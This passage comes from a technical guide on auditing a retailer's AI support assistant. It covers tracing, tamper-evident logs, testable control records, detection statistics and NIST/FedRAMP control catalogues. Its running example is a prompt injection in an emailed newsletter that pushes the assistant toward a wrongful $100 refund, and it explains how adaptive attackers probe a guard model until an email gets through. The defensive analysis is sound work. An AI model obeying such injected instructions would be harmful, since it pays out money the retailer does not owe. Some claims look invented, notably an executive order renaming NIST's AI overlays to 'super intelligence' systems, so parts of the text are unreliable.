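An investigator can see that the guard missed the injection by a wide margin and that the refund code stopped it. The score of 0.41 would be hard to interpret without the threshold. The guard's version matters too, because retraining can shift its scores.

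The trace has to include the checks that passed, because if the software logged only failures, a passed check would look the same as one that never ran. Version numbers are useful only if the retailer keeps the old versions, since nobody can look up "prompt version 58" once someone has overwritten it. If an employee had approved the refund, the trace would also need to include who approved it and when.

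### OpenTelemetry's conventions

The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes a common format for such records, so that tools from different suppliers can read them. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation, its start and end times, and the operation that triggered it. Each step in the table could be recorded as a span.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines field names for model calls, document searches and tool calls. For a model call, it has separate fields for the model the application requested and the model that generated the response. These can differ when a provider uses a general name for a series of dated versions. Other fields record the conversation's ID, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped.

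OpenTelemetry makes recording message text, retrieved documents, tool arguments and tool results optional, and advises against recording message text by default because it is often large and sensitive. A retailer that turns on tracing with default settings may therefore see that the assistant called the refund tool, but not the refund amount.

These definitions have no fields for a guard's score, threshold or verdict. Microsoft's own solution records each guard check as a child of the model or tool call it protects. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* describes the spans that its NeMo Guardrails library produces. The library's default engine builds them from an internal log after the request finishes, so a crash partway through might leave no spans. In May 2026, a contributor, eeee2345 (2026), proposed standard fields for detected threats, and a maintainer referred the discussion to another part of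 the project.

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still unfinished. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the provider field, version 1.38 added an event for evaluation results, and version 1.40 added document searches. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release by 21 August. Holloran's *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (2026) found that everything in the new repository was still marked "Development" on 4 December, meaning that names can change.

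The retailer can use the conventions now if it stays on one version. Otherwise an update could rename a field, and a nightly query for refused refunds would find none. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes Weaver, a project tool that can check a program's records against the conventions. The retailer could run it before each release.

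Fields with the same name can hold different quantities. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's excludes them. If the software copies both numbers into the same field, a heavily cached Anthropic call looks almost free. The convention specifies the total, so the retailer's software has to add Anthropic's cached tokens back in.

### Joining records from separate services

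A refund request may pass through the assistant, the search index, the model provider, the approval system and the payment system, each with its own log. To allow these logs to be joined, each service passes the next the trace ID and the ID of the span that made the call.

If the payment system drops the trace ID, an investigator has to match its records to the assistant's by order number, amount and time. That would probably work for Helen, but it could fail for Omar, whose two messages within a second might produce two refund requests for the same order and amount. Mismatched clocks are another problem, because a refund can appear to come before its approval if the payment system's clock is two seconds slow.

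Some links between records have to last longer than one request, because an approval may arrive three hours later or a conversation may continue the next day. If a help page turns out to contain hostile text, the retailer can find the affected replies only if each trace includes the page's ID and version.

The provider's platform may also run steps that the deployer's software does not capture. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic started a public beta in October that sends traces from its platform to the deployer's own monitoring tools. A similar beta feature for Anthropic's coding tool links each prompt to the model requests and tool calls it triggers.

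Missing records are hard to notice. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) warns that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that reporting stopped, and that one faulty transfer can drop events without warning while every service stays up. The retailer can check for lost records by comparing two independent counts. If the bank reports 2,000 refunds and the traces contain 1,985, someone has to find out why 15 are missing.

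### How much text to keep

The trace above contains no message text, so readers cannot tell from it what request the newsletter contained. The retailer has four main options for handling message text, and can combine them.

| What the retailer keeps | What staff can investigate | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Find the hostile sentence, check each claim, rerun the request | Little, but this option exposes the most personal data |
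| Redacted text | Find the hostile sentence, test a new guard on it | Establish whose details leaked, or rerun the exact request |
| Hashes | Confirm that a copy of an email is the one the assistant received, find identical emails | Read the text or find reworded copies |
| A random sample of full text | Estimate error rates, follow changes over time | Examine most individual complaints |

A hash is a short code that a function such as SHA-256 calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If Helen disputes what she wrote, the retailer can hash her copy of the email and compare the codes, provided both copies match to the last character. But hashes don't protect short, predictable data. A computer can hash every ten-digit phone number within minutes and look for a match, so the retailer should use a keyed hash,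 which can't be calculated without a secret key.

A 1% random sample is enough to track the overall error rate, but it has only a 1% chance of including the request behind any particular complaint. It is better to keep the text of every request that results in a refund, fails a check or leads to a complaint, and 1% of the rest. For the retailer, this means keeping 2,000 refund requests and about 1,000 ordinary requests a day, plus the failures and complaints. When error rates are calculated from these records, each ordinary request must be weighted by 100, or the refunds will dominate the result.

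This kind of selection has to wait until the outcome is known. OpenTelemetry's samplers can decide whether to keep a trace when it begins, before anyone can know that the refund check will fail. Complaints take days to arrive, so the software would have to hold all the text for perhaps a week before deleting most of it.

### Who can read the log

A log that records full text holds customers' emails, order records and the system prompt in one place, and more people may have access to it than to the order database. The log can also collect secrets that nobody meant to record. *How to Find PII and Secrets in OpenTelemetry Data* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank where a program's launch command included a password. The tracing software copied the whole command into every span and sent it to the bank's outside monitoring supplier. Kröhling's company sells tools for finding such data, but the mechanism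 is simple enough to make the account believable. Redacting only the messages would have missed the password, so scans need to cover every field.

For production use, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text of requests and outputs in a separate store and putting only a reference to it in the span, though it has not yet documented a common format for these references. Engineers can then investigate delays and failed checks without reading anyone's email. A smaller group can open the text of a particular case, for a stated reason and a limited time, and the store should log each access. Sampling the traces does not necessarily make the store smaller, because OpenTelemetry recommends calling the upload code whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The store therefore needs its own deletion schedule, which must also comply with retention and privacy law.

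The text is still dangerous after it is stored. If the retailer asks a language model to summarise last week's failures, that model will receive the newsletter's instruction, so it should have no access to the refund tool.

### Detecting changes to the log

Some of the people who can edit a log may have a reason to do so, such as an engineer who switched off the refund check by mistake. A hash chain makes edits detectable. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

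hashᵢ = H(hashᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a design for such a log. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, and a verifier recalculates the whole chain and reports the first mismatch. If someone changes "refused" to "allowed" in Helen's trace, that entry's hash no longer matches, and correcting the hash causes a mismatch at the next entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026) also numbers the entries, so its verifier can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one.

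Anyone who controls the whole log can get around this by making the change and recalculating every later hash. The retailer's log might grow by a million entries a day, which an ordinary computer can rehash in seconds. Cutting entries off the end is even easier because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) notes, the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

The remedy is to regularly deposit the latest hash and the number of entries with someone outside the retailer's control. With hourly deposits, the records of up to about 4,200 requests could be changed without detection at any time. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, suggests a deposit after every privileged action where the risk is high. For the retailer's 2,000 refunds a day, that would mean one deposit every 43 seconds on average, which is easily manageable.

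*VCT* (2026) describes an older scheme by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey that keeps changing the secret key so that an attacker who takes over the machine cannot alter earlier entries without detection. *VCT* also notes that a single chain is a poor fit for conversations that branch, for example when a user edits an earlier message.

*aiAuthZ* can delete personal data without breaking the hash chain because it hashes a digest of the text instead of the stored text. The software can erase Helen's email, add an entry recording the erasure, and leave the chain valid. Because the digest remains, short messages need a keyed hash here too.

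None of this proves that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the guard crashes and faulty code records "passed", the chain preserves the false verdict. The chain also can't reveal an event that was never logged, such as a refund that bypassed the checks. Comparing the log with the bank's records could reveal that refund, because the bank's records don't depend on the retailer's software.

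### What a trace can reconstruct

Even an accurate and complete log leaves some questions unanswered. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing agents' actions and classifies the links between steps by the evidence needed to establish them.

Software can directly record that the model received the newsletter and later requested $100, but not that the newsletter caused the request, because the model might have made the same mistake without it. Establishing a cause usually requires running the request again with something changed, or tracking how information moves through the system. To determine whether the returns page supports a reply, a person or a judge model has to compare the two texts. The model's own explanation is the weakest evidence, since it may cite a page the model did not use or omit a memory the model acted on.

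Some questions will therefore remain even with more detailed logging. Wang and colleagues recommend recording each step but not every token, and spending the remaining budget on replaying requests and on consistent human labelling. This is good advice for the retailer, whose eight-step trace already covers most of what software can observe directly.

The survey also found that many current systems do one or two jobs well, such as recording steps or checking claims, but few combine them. None of the 25 benchmarks it lists tests the whole chain from evidence and tool calls to the final action and any repair. There is also no agreed measure of how complete a trace is, partly because there is no record of what is missing.

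Wang and colleagues compared tracing systems whose published descriptions don't mention any protection against later edits. Some products may still have it, so it is worth asking suppliers. Wang and colleagues built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works, without a second independent coder, and warn that it isn't exhaustive. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists several newer projects that use hash chains for agents' logs, and a draft internet standard for the log format.

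The retailer could test whether the newsletter caused the $100 request by replaying Helen's email twenty times with the newsletter and twenty times without it, using a refund tool that pays nothing. If the model requests $100 in 14 of the first twenty runs and none of the second twenty, the newsletter is almost certainly the cause. One run of each would prove little. The test needs the full text, the old prompt and the same model version, so the retailer should run it before the text is deleted or the provider retires the model.

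## Writing a control record that can be tested

The trace of Helen's email shows what the assistant and its checks did. To judge whether they worked correctly, an auditor also has to know what the retailer intended them to do. That belongs in a control record, the written description of a single control. The record is useful only if someone outside the team could compare it with the evidence and tell whether the retailer is doing what it promised.

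### Policies, controls, tests and evidence

A policy states what an organisation wants, such as that the assistant never refunds more than the retailer owes. A control is whatever enforces the policy, here the code that compares each refund with the price paid. A test checks whether the control works, perhaps by requesting $340 for a $34 kettle from a test account. Evidence is what the test or normal operation leaves behind, such as the refused call in the trace and a bank statement with no matching payment.

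A signed policy doesn't by itself stop a refund, and a settings page can show that the refund check is on even if the check doesn't work. NIST lists three methods for assessing a control: examining documents and systems, interviewing staff, and testing. It defines a test as exercising something under specified conditions "to compare actual with expected behavior". An assessor can make that comparison only if the control record states the expected behaviour.

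Suppose the retailer's record says "We monitor AI outputs." That would be true even if one engineer had read only one reply, so no auditor could find it false. Security plans had a similar problem before generative AI. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, recalls that when NIST reviewed agencies' security plans in 1990, it could not tell whether they were real plans or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement".

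Several of the retailer's activities could count as monitoring outputs, and each needs its own record. For the nightly test, the statement could become:

> Every night at 2 a.m., software sends 1,000 fixed requests to a copy of the assistant. If fewer than 94.8% of the answers are correct, it repeats the run immediately. If the second run also falls below 94.8%, the software alerts the engineer on duty, who within 30 minutes either suspends the refund tool or records a reason for leaving it on.

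An outsider could prove this false by finding a night with no run, or an alert that nobody answered for 50 minutes.

### The fields of a record

The record should begin by stating the risk as a specific loss, such as paying a refund the retailer doesn't owe. "AI risk" is too broad to test against. The scope lists what the control covers and what it leaves out, because readers will otherwise assume that a check on emails also covers chat. The owner should be one person or role with the authority to change or switch off the control.

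The next fields describe how the control works. The trigger is the event that starts it, and the operation lists its steps in enough detail for a colleague to repeat them. The threshold is the value at which the control acts. A response time needs a starting point, since "within 30 minutes" could be counted from the fault, the alert or the moment someone reads the alert.

The evidence field describes the evidence the control produces and where to find it. The test field gives the method, the frequency and the result that counts as a pass. Known limits are failures the retailer expects even when the control works as designed. An exception is a case the retailer has chosen to exclude from the control. It needs a reason, an approver and an end date, or it will probably become permanent.

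The change history should show whether each edit affected the control's meaning. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), the current list of security outcomes for cloud companies, has a dated history for every item. An entry from 31 October 2026 gives the old wording of a rule on supply-chain risk, with a note that the new word order makes no material difference.

Published formats have similar fields. A preview version of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* included the resources to check, the automatic and manual checks, how often each runs and the current status. The control format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, requires every control to have an objective and a list of requirements that someone must verify, so a control with no test would not fit.

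Here are three completed records for the retailer.

| Field | Input validation | Output verification | Behaviour tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Guard model on emails | Refund check | Nightly fixed test |
| Risk | An instruction in an email causes a wrongful refund or a misleading reply | The assistant pays more than the retailer owes, or pays on someone else's order | A change to the model, prompt or help pages makes answers worse and nobody notices |
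| Scope | Text of incoming emails; not chat, images or help pages | Every refund the assistant requests; not refunds that staff enter | 1,000 questions in English on orders, returns and refunds |
| Owner | Head of application security | Payments engineering manager | Support product manager |
| Trigger | An email arrives | The model produces a refund call | 2 a.m. daily, and before each release |
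| Operation | Guard 3.2 scores the email before the first model call; software holds flagged emails for staff | Code locks the order, compares the call with the order, login, earlier refunds and approvals, then pays or refuses | Software questions a copy that pays no money and compares the replies with stored answers |
| Threshold | Score above 0.85 | Refuse anything above the amount owed; require approval above $100, or above $150 per customer in 30 days | Below 94.8% correct in two consecutive runs |
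| Response time | Hold immediately; staff review within four working hours | Refuse immediately; staff decide on approvals within one working day | Engineer acts within 30 minutes of the alert |
| Evidence | Guard version, score and verdict in each trace; staff decisions | Rule version and verdict in each trace; daily comparison with bank records | Result of each question, model and prompt versions, times of alert and response |
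| Test | Monthly: flag at least 167 of 300 new attacks, and at most 27 of 20,000 ordinary emails | Weekly and before each code release: send 40 forbidden calls, including two at once; no money may move | Monthly: give a copy a 60-day returns page, which makes about 40 answers wrong; the alert must arrive |
| Known limits | Misses about 40% of test attacks; the test uses fixed attacks only | Cannot tell whether an item is really damaged | Misses faults outside its questions; a fall to exactly 94.8% sets off the alert about one night in four |
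| Exceptions | Two couriers' automatic emails skip the guard until 31 January 2027 because they cannot lead to a refund; head of security approved | None | No alerts for up to two hours during planned model changes; owner logs each one |
| Change history | 12 November 2026: raised threshold from 0.5 to 0.85; passed retest | 3 November 2026: rule version 9 added the 30-day limit; passed retest | 20 October 2026: added 50 questions on late parcels; measured new baseline |

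The figure in the last column is one night in four because both the first run and the rerun must fall below the threshold. Each has about an even chance of doing so if the assistant's true pass rate has fallen to 94.8%. If the rate falls to 94% and the standard deviation is still 0.4 percentage points, both runs fall below it about 95% of the time.

### Documenting a control that sometimes fails

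The first record includes the guard's miss rate, about 40% of test attacks. The retailer chose this strict threshold because, by the earlier arithmetic, a looser one would cost more in false alarms than it saved in refunds. Someone who reads only "a guard model screens all emails" will probably assume it catches nearly everything, and may remove the refund limit as unnecessary.

An error rate means little unless the record describes the population it came from. Suppose the guard flagged 180 of 300 attacks and 20 of 20,000 ordinary emails. The record should say that the attacks were new emails in English from the retailer's red team, and that none were in the guard's training data. It should also say that the ordinary emails were a random sample from October, and that staff read the flagged ones to make sure they were harmless.

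The record also needs to describe the attacker the test assumed. A draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) published in November sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which are convenient headings for this part of the record. The retailer's test assumed an attacker who wants a refund the company doesn't owe. The attacker has one account with real orders, can send ten emails an hour and knows about the $100 limit, but cannot see the guard's scores.

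A confidence interval shows how much each result could vary by chance. The detection rate is 60% (180 of 300), with a 95% interval of about 54% to 65%. The false positive rate is 0.1% (20 of 20,000), with a 95% interval of about 0.06% to 0.15%. These intervals account only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the red team's emails are easier to detect than a criminal's.

An error rate becomes a commitment when the retailer decides in advance which result counts as a failure. If the retailer promised to detect 60%, a guard with a true rate of exactly 60% would fail about half of all tests. The retailer could instead promise at least 50% and require 167 detections out of 300, the lowest result that puts the whole interval above 50%. A guard that still detects 60% will pass about 94% of the time, while one that has dropped to 50% will pass about 3%. The limit of 27 ordinary emails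 in the table works the same way for a promised false positive rate below 0.2%.

### What 300 tests without a failure can establish

If a new version of the guard flags all 300 attacks, the usual formula for a margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero, as if the test had proved the guard perfect. Winkler, Smith and Fryback's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that the standard formula fails in this case.

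The solution is to ask how high the true miss rate p could be before a clean result became implausible. If the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. The simpler formula 3/n gives nearly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. They recommended it for samples larger than 30.

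| Result | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 misses in 30 | 9.5% |
| 0 misses in 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 miss in 300 | 1.6% |
| 0 misses in 3,000 | 0.1% |

Some statisticians prefer a two-sided interval. Bland (2013), in *Detecting a single event*, uses the value of p that gives a 2.5% chance of no events, which raises the bound for 300 tests to 1.2%. The record should name the method, because auditors using different methods could calculate different bounds from the same result.

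O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, lists the rule's conditions: independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. A test set can easily fail the first condition. If the red team wrote ten attacks and reworded each 30 times, the guard may treat all 30 versions of an attack alike, and the test would then count as about ten independent attempts. With no misses in ten, the bound is 26%.

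An adaptive attacker breaks the condition of constant probability. Suppose the guard's true miss rate on new attack emails is 1%, just inside the bound. Someone who sends 300 different emails has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, chance of getting at least one past the guard. At ten emails an hour, that takes 30 hours from one account. The attacker can then resend the successful email, and the guard will miss it every time because a classifier gives the same text the same score. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 300 attempts.

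The 1% bound is still useful for comparing versions of the guard and for attackers who reuse attacks they find online. For an adaptive attacker, the record needs a different measurement, such as how much work the red team needed to succeed. "Two testers got through after 90 attempts, and found four working emails in five days" gives the retailer an idea of how much effort an attack takes. This is not an upper bound on the risk either, because a better tester might succeed sooner.

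### Evidence that a check ran and evidence that it worked

Helen's trace is excellent evidence that the guard ran, but the guard missed the newsletter's instruction. A log with a million such entries could show that the retailer never skipped the check, but not how many attacks the check missed.

NIST (2022) describes its assessment procedures as verifying that controls are implemented, meet their objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. The retailer needs different evidence for each of these when it assesses the guard. It can show that the guard is in place by comparing the number of emails its mail server received with the number of guard scores. The monthly test of 300 attacks checks whether the guard meets its objective.

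The outcome is that the retailer pays only refunds it owes, which staff can check by examining paid refunds. If they review 300 chosen at random and find none wrong, up to 1% of all paid refunds could still be wrong. With 2,000 refunds a day averaging $30, that would be up to 20 wrongful refunds a day, costing $600.

A month without alarms may mean that the guard has stopped working. The retailer can check by sending a known attack through the live email system every hour, from a test account with no real orders. If the guard doesn't flag it within five minutes, someone gets an alert. Passing this test shows that the guard still recognises the known attack, but it may miss every new one.

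FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, the rules for a pilot programme, bars assessors from relying on screenshots, configuration dumps or other static output, except to judge the process that produced them. Assessors also may not treat a procedure document as proof that staff follow the procedure. They must check whether the company's own validation covers every system it should and consistently produces the promised result. These limits are reasonable, because a screenshot of the 0.85 threshold proves only what the setting was at the time of the screenshot.

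The pilot rules required automated checks at least every three or seven days and other checks every three months. A failure of the checking process itself counted as a vulnerability, just like a failed check. The retailer should treat both failures the same way, so that a night when the fixed test didn't run gets the same attention as a night when it failed.

### Changes that should trigger a retest

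A test result applies to the version of the application that staff tested. The current *Key Security Indicators* from FedRAMP include automatic testing of changes throughout deployment and continual checks for configuration drift, where settings gradually move away from what the company intended. For the retailer, these changes should trigger a retest:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version, or signs of an unannounced change | The full fixed test, refund calls and the accuracy of any judge model |
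| Edited system prompt | The full fixed test |
| Retrained guard or new threshold | Detection and false positive rates, on new samples |
| New tool, wider permissions or a higher limit | Forbidden calls for that tool, and the risk field of every related record |
| New returns policy or help pages | The expected answers, then the fixed test |
| New language, channel or type of customer | The guard's false positives and the redactor's misses on that group's messages |
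| New logging software or a renamed field | Whether reports still find failures that staff have planted |
| Successful attack or newly published technique | The control that missed it, with similar attacks |

The monthly tests are still necessary when nothing on this list has happened, because attackers' methods change even if the application doesn't. NIST recommends continuous monitoring and updating partly for this reason.

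Running every test after a spelling correction would waste time, so it makes sense to divide changes into categories. FedRAMP's new rules do this for significant changes, and each category has its own notification requirements. The retailer should write its categories down in advance, since an engineer who wants to release a change today has a reason to call it minor. The effects of prompt edits are especially easy to underestimate, as Anthropic found with its instruction to keep replies short.

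The record needs updating along with the test. In early 2026, FedRAMP proposed that companies update their security documents by the end of the calendar month following a significant change. A change on 1 February could therefore leave a description out of date for 58 days. That delay may be tolerable for a document that customers read before buying, but it is too long for the record an engineer consults during an attack. The retailer should update the record in the same release as the code.

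### Machine-readable records in OSCAL

If a control record's fields are structured data rather than text in a word-processor file, software can check every night for overdue tests, expired exceptions and owners who have left the company. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a standard format for such data. *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) compares it to the shipping container, which let ports handle different kinds of cargo with the same equipment.

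OSCAL has seven released models, or document types, in three layers. Files can be written in XML, JSON or YAML, and software can convert between these formats without losing information. The refund check would appear in all seven models.

| Layer | Model | What it would contain for the refund check |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Catalogue | The requirement that refunds never exceed what the retailer owes |
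| Control | Profile | The selection of requirements that apply to this assistant |
| Implementation | Component definition | The refund code and the requirements it supports |
| Implementation | System security plan | How the live assistant uses that code, and who is responsible |
| Assessment | Assessment plan | The 40 forbidden calls and when to send them |
| Assessment | Assessment results | What happened to each call |
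| Assessment | Plan of action and milestones | Any failure, its fix and the deadline |

NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* describes a results file that separates what assessors did from what they concluded. A log records each action with its start and end times. An observation holds a piece of evidence, such as "call 17 refused, no payment made", and a finding records a conclusion drawn from one or more observations. The file can also identify false positives and give the results an expiry date. Whenever the file changes, it needs a new identifier and modification time so that software can recognise an altered copy.

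Tools can produce some of this automatically. Lula's *Assessment Results* describes an open-source program that runs checks and writes an OSCAL finding of "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each control. That suits the refund check, but a guard with 60% detection can't be given either finding until someone sets a pass mark. Under the commitment above, 180 detections out of 300 would be "satisfied" and 160 would be "not satisfied".

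The rates can go into custom properties, which OSCAL allows for any useful purpose, according to NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Reference*. The reference also describes hashes for linked files, so an auditor can confirm that the test emails haven't changed. However, another company's software may not recognise a property called "detection rate" and could display "satisfied" without it, so the retailer should repeat the rate in the text of the finding.

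Few companies use OSCAL. FedRAMP reports that it processed more than 100 authorisations in 2025 under its older process, and that none of the submissions used OSCAL. It now wants structured data but argues that no single format is necessary, because software can convert between formats. A small retailer could reasonably start with its own JSON file with the twelve fields above, and convert it if a customer or auditor asks for OSCAL.

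Whatever format it chooses, the retailer should generate the readable document from the data, because two separately edited versions will eventually disagree and nobody will know which one applies. Only the machine-readable version of FedRAMP's own rulebook is authoritative, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). That rulebook becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

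A structured record can still be false, because a program can confirm that the "last tested" field contains a recent date but not that anyone ran the test. FedRAMP holds that automatically producing and reviewing documents is not automated security assessment.

### AI tools that gather evidence about AI controls

Collecting evidence is tedious, and companies increasingly have AI tools that could do it. Vance (2026) reports in *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* that NIST published a preliminary guide in August on using AI for analysis and reporting under its Cybersecurity Framework. Iorga and Nguyen go much further, describing an AI agent that detects when a configuration change has invalidated some controls. With no human input, it updates the assessment results, writes a plan to fix the problem, may carry out the fix, and starts a new assessment to confirm that the fix worked.

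That agent would be assessing its own repair. If it misunderstood the original fault, it would probably repeat the mistake when checking the result. Similarly, if the retailer's evidence tool and assistant use the same model, both may misread an email in the same way. An injected instruction in the logs could also influence what the tool reports. Kashyap raises the question in the title of an October opinion piece, *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?* (2026).

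FedRAMP's proposal from early 2026 defines "deterministic telemetry" as verifiable data that comes directly from an authoritative source and that someone else could reproduce. It does not count output from generative AI as a factual record of a system's state. By this definition, the refused $100 call in the payment system's log is evidence, but an AI-written summary that "refund controls operated effectively in November" is not.

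The distinction needs care when the control is itself a model. The log can prove that the guard gave Helen's email a score of 0.41, but the score is only the guard's estimate of whether the email contained an attack, which is a matter of judgement. A record should therefore present "the guard flagged 100 emails" as a measurement and "the retailer received 100 attacks" as a conclusion that needs staff review.

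AI can still do much of the work if ordinary code produces the evidence. For example, the retailer could ask a model to write a database query that finds emails without a guard score. An engineer checks the query, and code runs it and saves the query, the result and a hash of both. An auditor can rerun the query without trusting the model. The evidence tool needs only read access to the logs, and it should not be able to edit a control record or close a failed test.

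If the tool also has to interpret what it finds, it needs its own control record. Staff could plant 20 gaps in a copy of the logs, such as missing test runs and refunds without approval, and count how many the tool reports. If it reports 17, its detection rate is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 95%. Someone at the retailer must still answer for the result. FedRAMP (2026) holds cloud companies responsible for the accuracy of their certification documents even when a third party helps to prepare them, and the same should apply when software helps.

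## How the controls fit into security audits and control catalogues

An outside auditor will compare the retailer's three control records with a published list of requirements. Most such lists were written for databases and web forms, but they include counterparts to input validation, output verification and behaviour tracking, so the retailer can extend its existing security programme. The retailer will rarely find answers in these lists to new questions, such as how many attacks a filter may miss.

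### Older counterparts in NIST SP 800-53

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls, counting optional enhancements. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies borrow from it. Each control's code shows its family, such as SI for "system and information integrity" or AU for "audit and accountability". A companion document selects separate baselines of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

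| SP 800-53 control | What the original text asks | In the moderate baseline? | What generative AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-10, input validation | Check the validity of the inputs that the organisation names | Yes | Free text, retrieved pages and tool results, with no definition of "valid" |
| SI-15, output filtering | Check that output from named programs matches the expected content | No | Replies that differ every time, and tool calls that move money |
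| SI-4, system monitoring | Detect attacks, unauthorised connections and unauthorised use | Yes | Hostile instructions in messages from legitimate users |
| CA-7, continuous monitoring | Choose metrics and frequencies, keep assessing the controls and respond to the results | Yes | Answer quality as a metric, and changes that nobody at the company made |
| AU family, audit records | Decide which events to log, record them, review them and protect the log | Yes, for the main controls | Model and prompt versions, retrieved documents, scores and thresholds |

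SI-10 has a blank where the organisation lists the inputs it will check. A company could write "web order form" there and meet the control while its assistant reads unchecked emails and help pages. The retailer should list everything that enters the model's context. NIST's guidance for SI-10 suggests checking character set, length, numerical range and acceptable values. These checks cover most of the retailer's fixed rules but nothing that a guard model does. The guidance for an optional enhancement, SI-10(6), recommends parameterised interfaces to prevent injection. The retailer can use those for its order database but not for a prompt.

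The guidance for SI-15 also mentions SQL injection. If a query for one customer returns the whole customer table, the filter should stop the output and alert someone. The same approach suits a refund call, because the retailer can define the expected content exactly, but it suits a written reply less well, because nobody can list the acceptable replies in advance. SI-15 is in none of the three baselines, so a company could implement the whole moderate baseline without checking any of its model's output.

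Two controls each cover part of behaviour tracking. SI-4 is mainly about attackers and misuse. The newsletter in Helen's email came from an authenticated customer over a permitted connection, so conventional monitoring would find nothing unusual unless it also examined the text. CA-7 is about whether the organisation's controls still work, and the nightly test fits it well. But if the assistant starts promising customers 60 days to return a toaster, there may be no attacker and no broken control. CA-7 would help only if the retailer had chosen answer accuracy as one of its metrics.

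The AU family needs the least adaptation. AU-3 requires each record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved. Other AU controls cover alerts when logging fails (AU-5), protecting logs from tampering (AU-9) and retaining them (AU-11). For Helen's blocked refund, the AU-3 fields would cover the refusal at 10:14 but not the model and prompt versions in the retailer's trace.

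### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is writing overlays that explain how to apply the catalogue to AI. An overlay adapts existing controls to one kind of system by selecting controls, filling in their blanks, changing their wording or adding advice. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says the overlays build on SP 800-53 because the security of AI depends heavily on the infrastructure it runs on, and because many organisations already implement SP 800-53 and assess the results.

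The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). Its name changed in October 2026 to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* adds that earlier documents keep their old wording, so both names will remain in use. SI, the new abbreviation for AI, is also the code for the control family that contains SI-10 and SI-15, so a control record that refers to "SI controls" should give their numbers.

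The overlay for generative AI has not appeared. NIST (2026) set out the plan in an outline for a January workshop:

| Planned document | Subject |
|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and method |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| NISTIR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| NISTIR 8605D | AI agents, single and multiple |

NIST intended to publish the first two as drafts by the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. When it updated the project page on 20 October, the only overlay text available was still the January outline for predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures or rank job applicants. The retailer's assistant both writes replies and pays refunds, so it will probably need 8605B and 8605D, and 8605D is due last.

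In the outline, NIST adds explanatory guidance to eleven sample controls without changing the wording of any requirement. For one of them, vulnerability scanning, it also fills in a blank in the control's text, recommending a scan after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline. NIST proposes SI-10, SI-15, SI-4, CA-7, AU-2 and AU-6 for the finished overlay too, but has not yet written guidance for them. It describes the list as incomplete and invites suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

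Some of the sample guidance already suits the retailer. For least privilege (AC-6), NIST counts services and AI agents among the identities that should get only the access they need, and suggests giving each its own account. For impact analysis (CM-4), it warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour.

Other parts will not carry over. For malicious code (SI-3(8)), NIST suggests parsing inputs for system commands, much as software identifies SQL injection. That is reasonable for a model that receives sensor readings, but it would do little for an assistant that reads email, because a hostile instruction there is an ordinary sentence. If the generative overlay repeats this advice without adding limits on what the model can do, deployers will trust filtering too much.

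NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them, so the retailer could write its own short overlay now. The overlay would list the inputs for SI-10, add SI-15 to the retailer's baseline and name the nightly pass rate as a CA-7 metric.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

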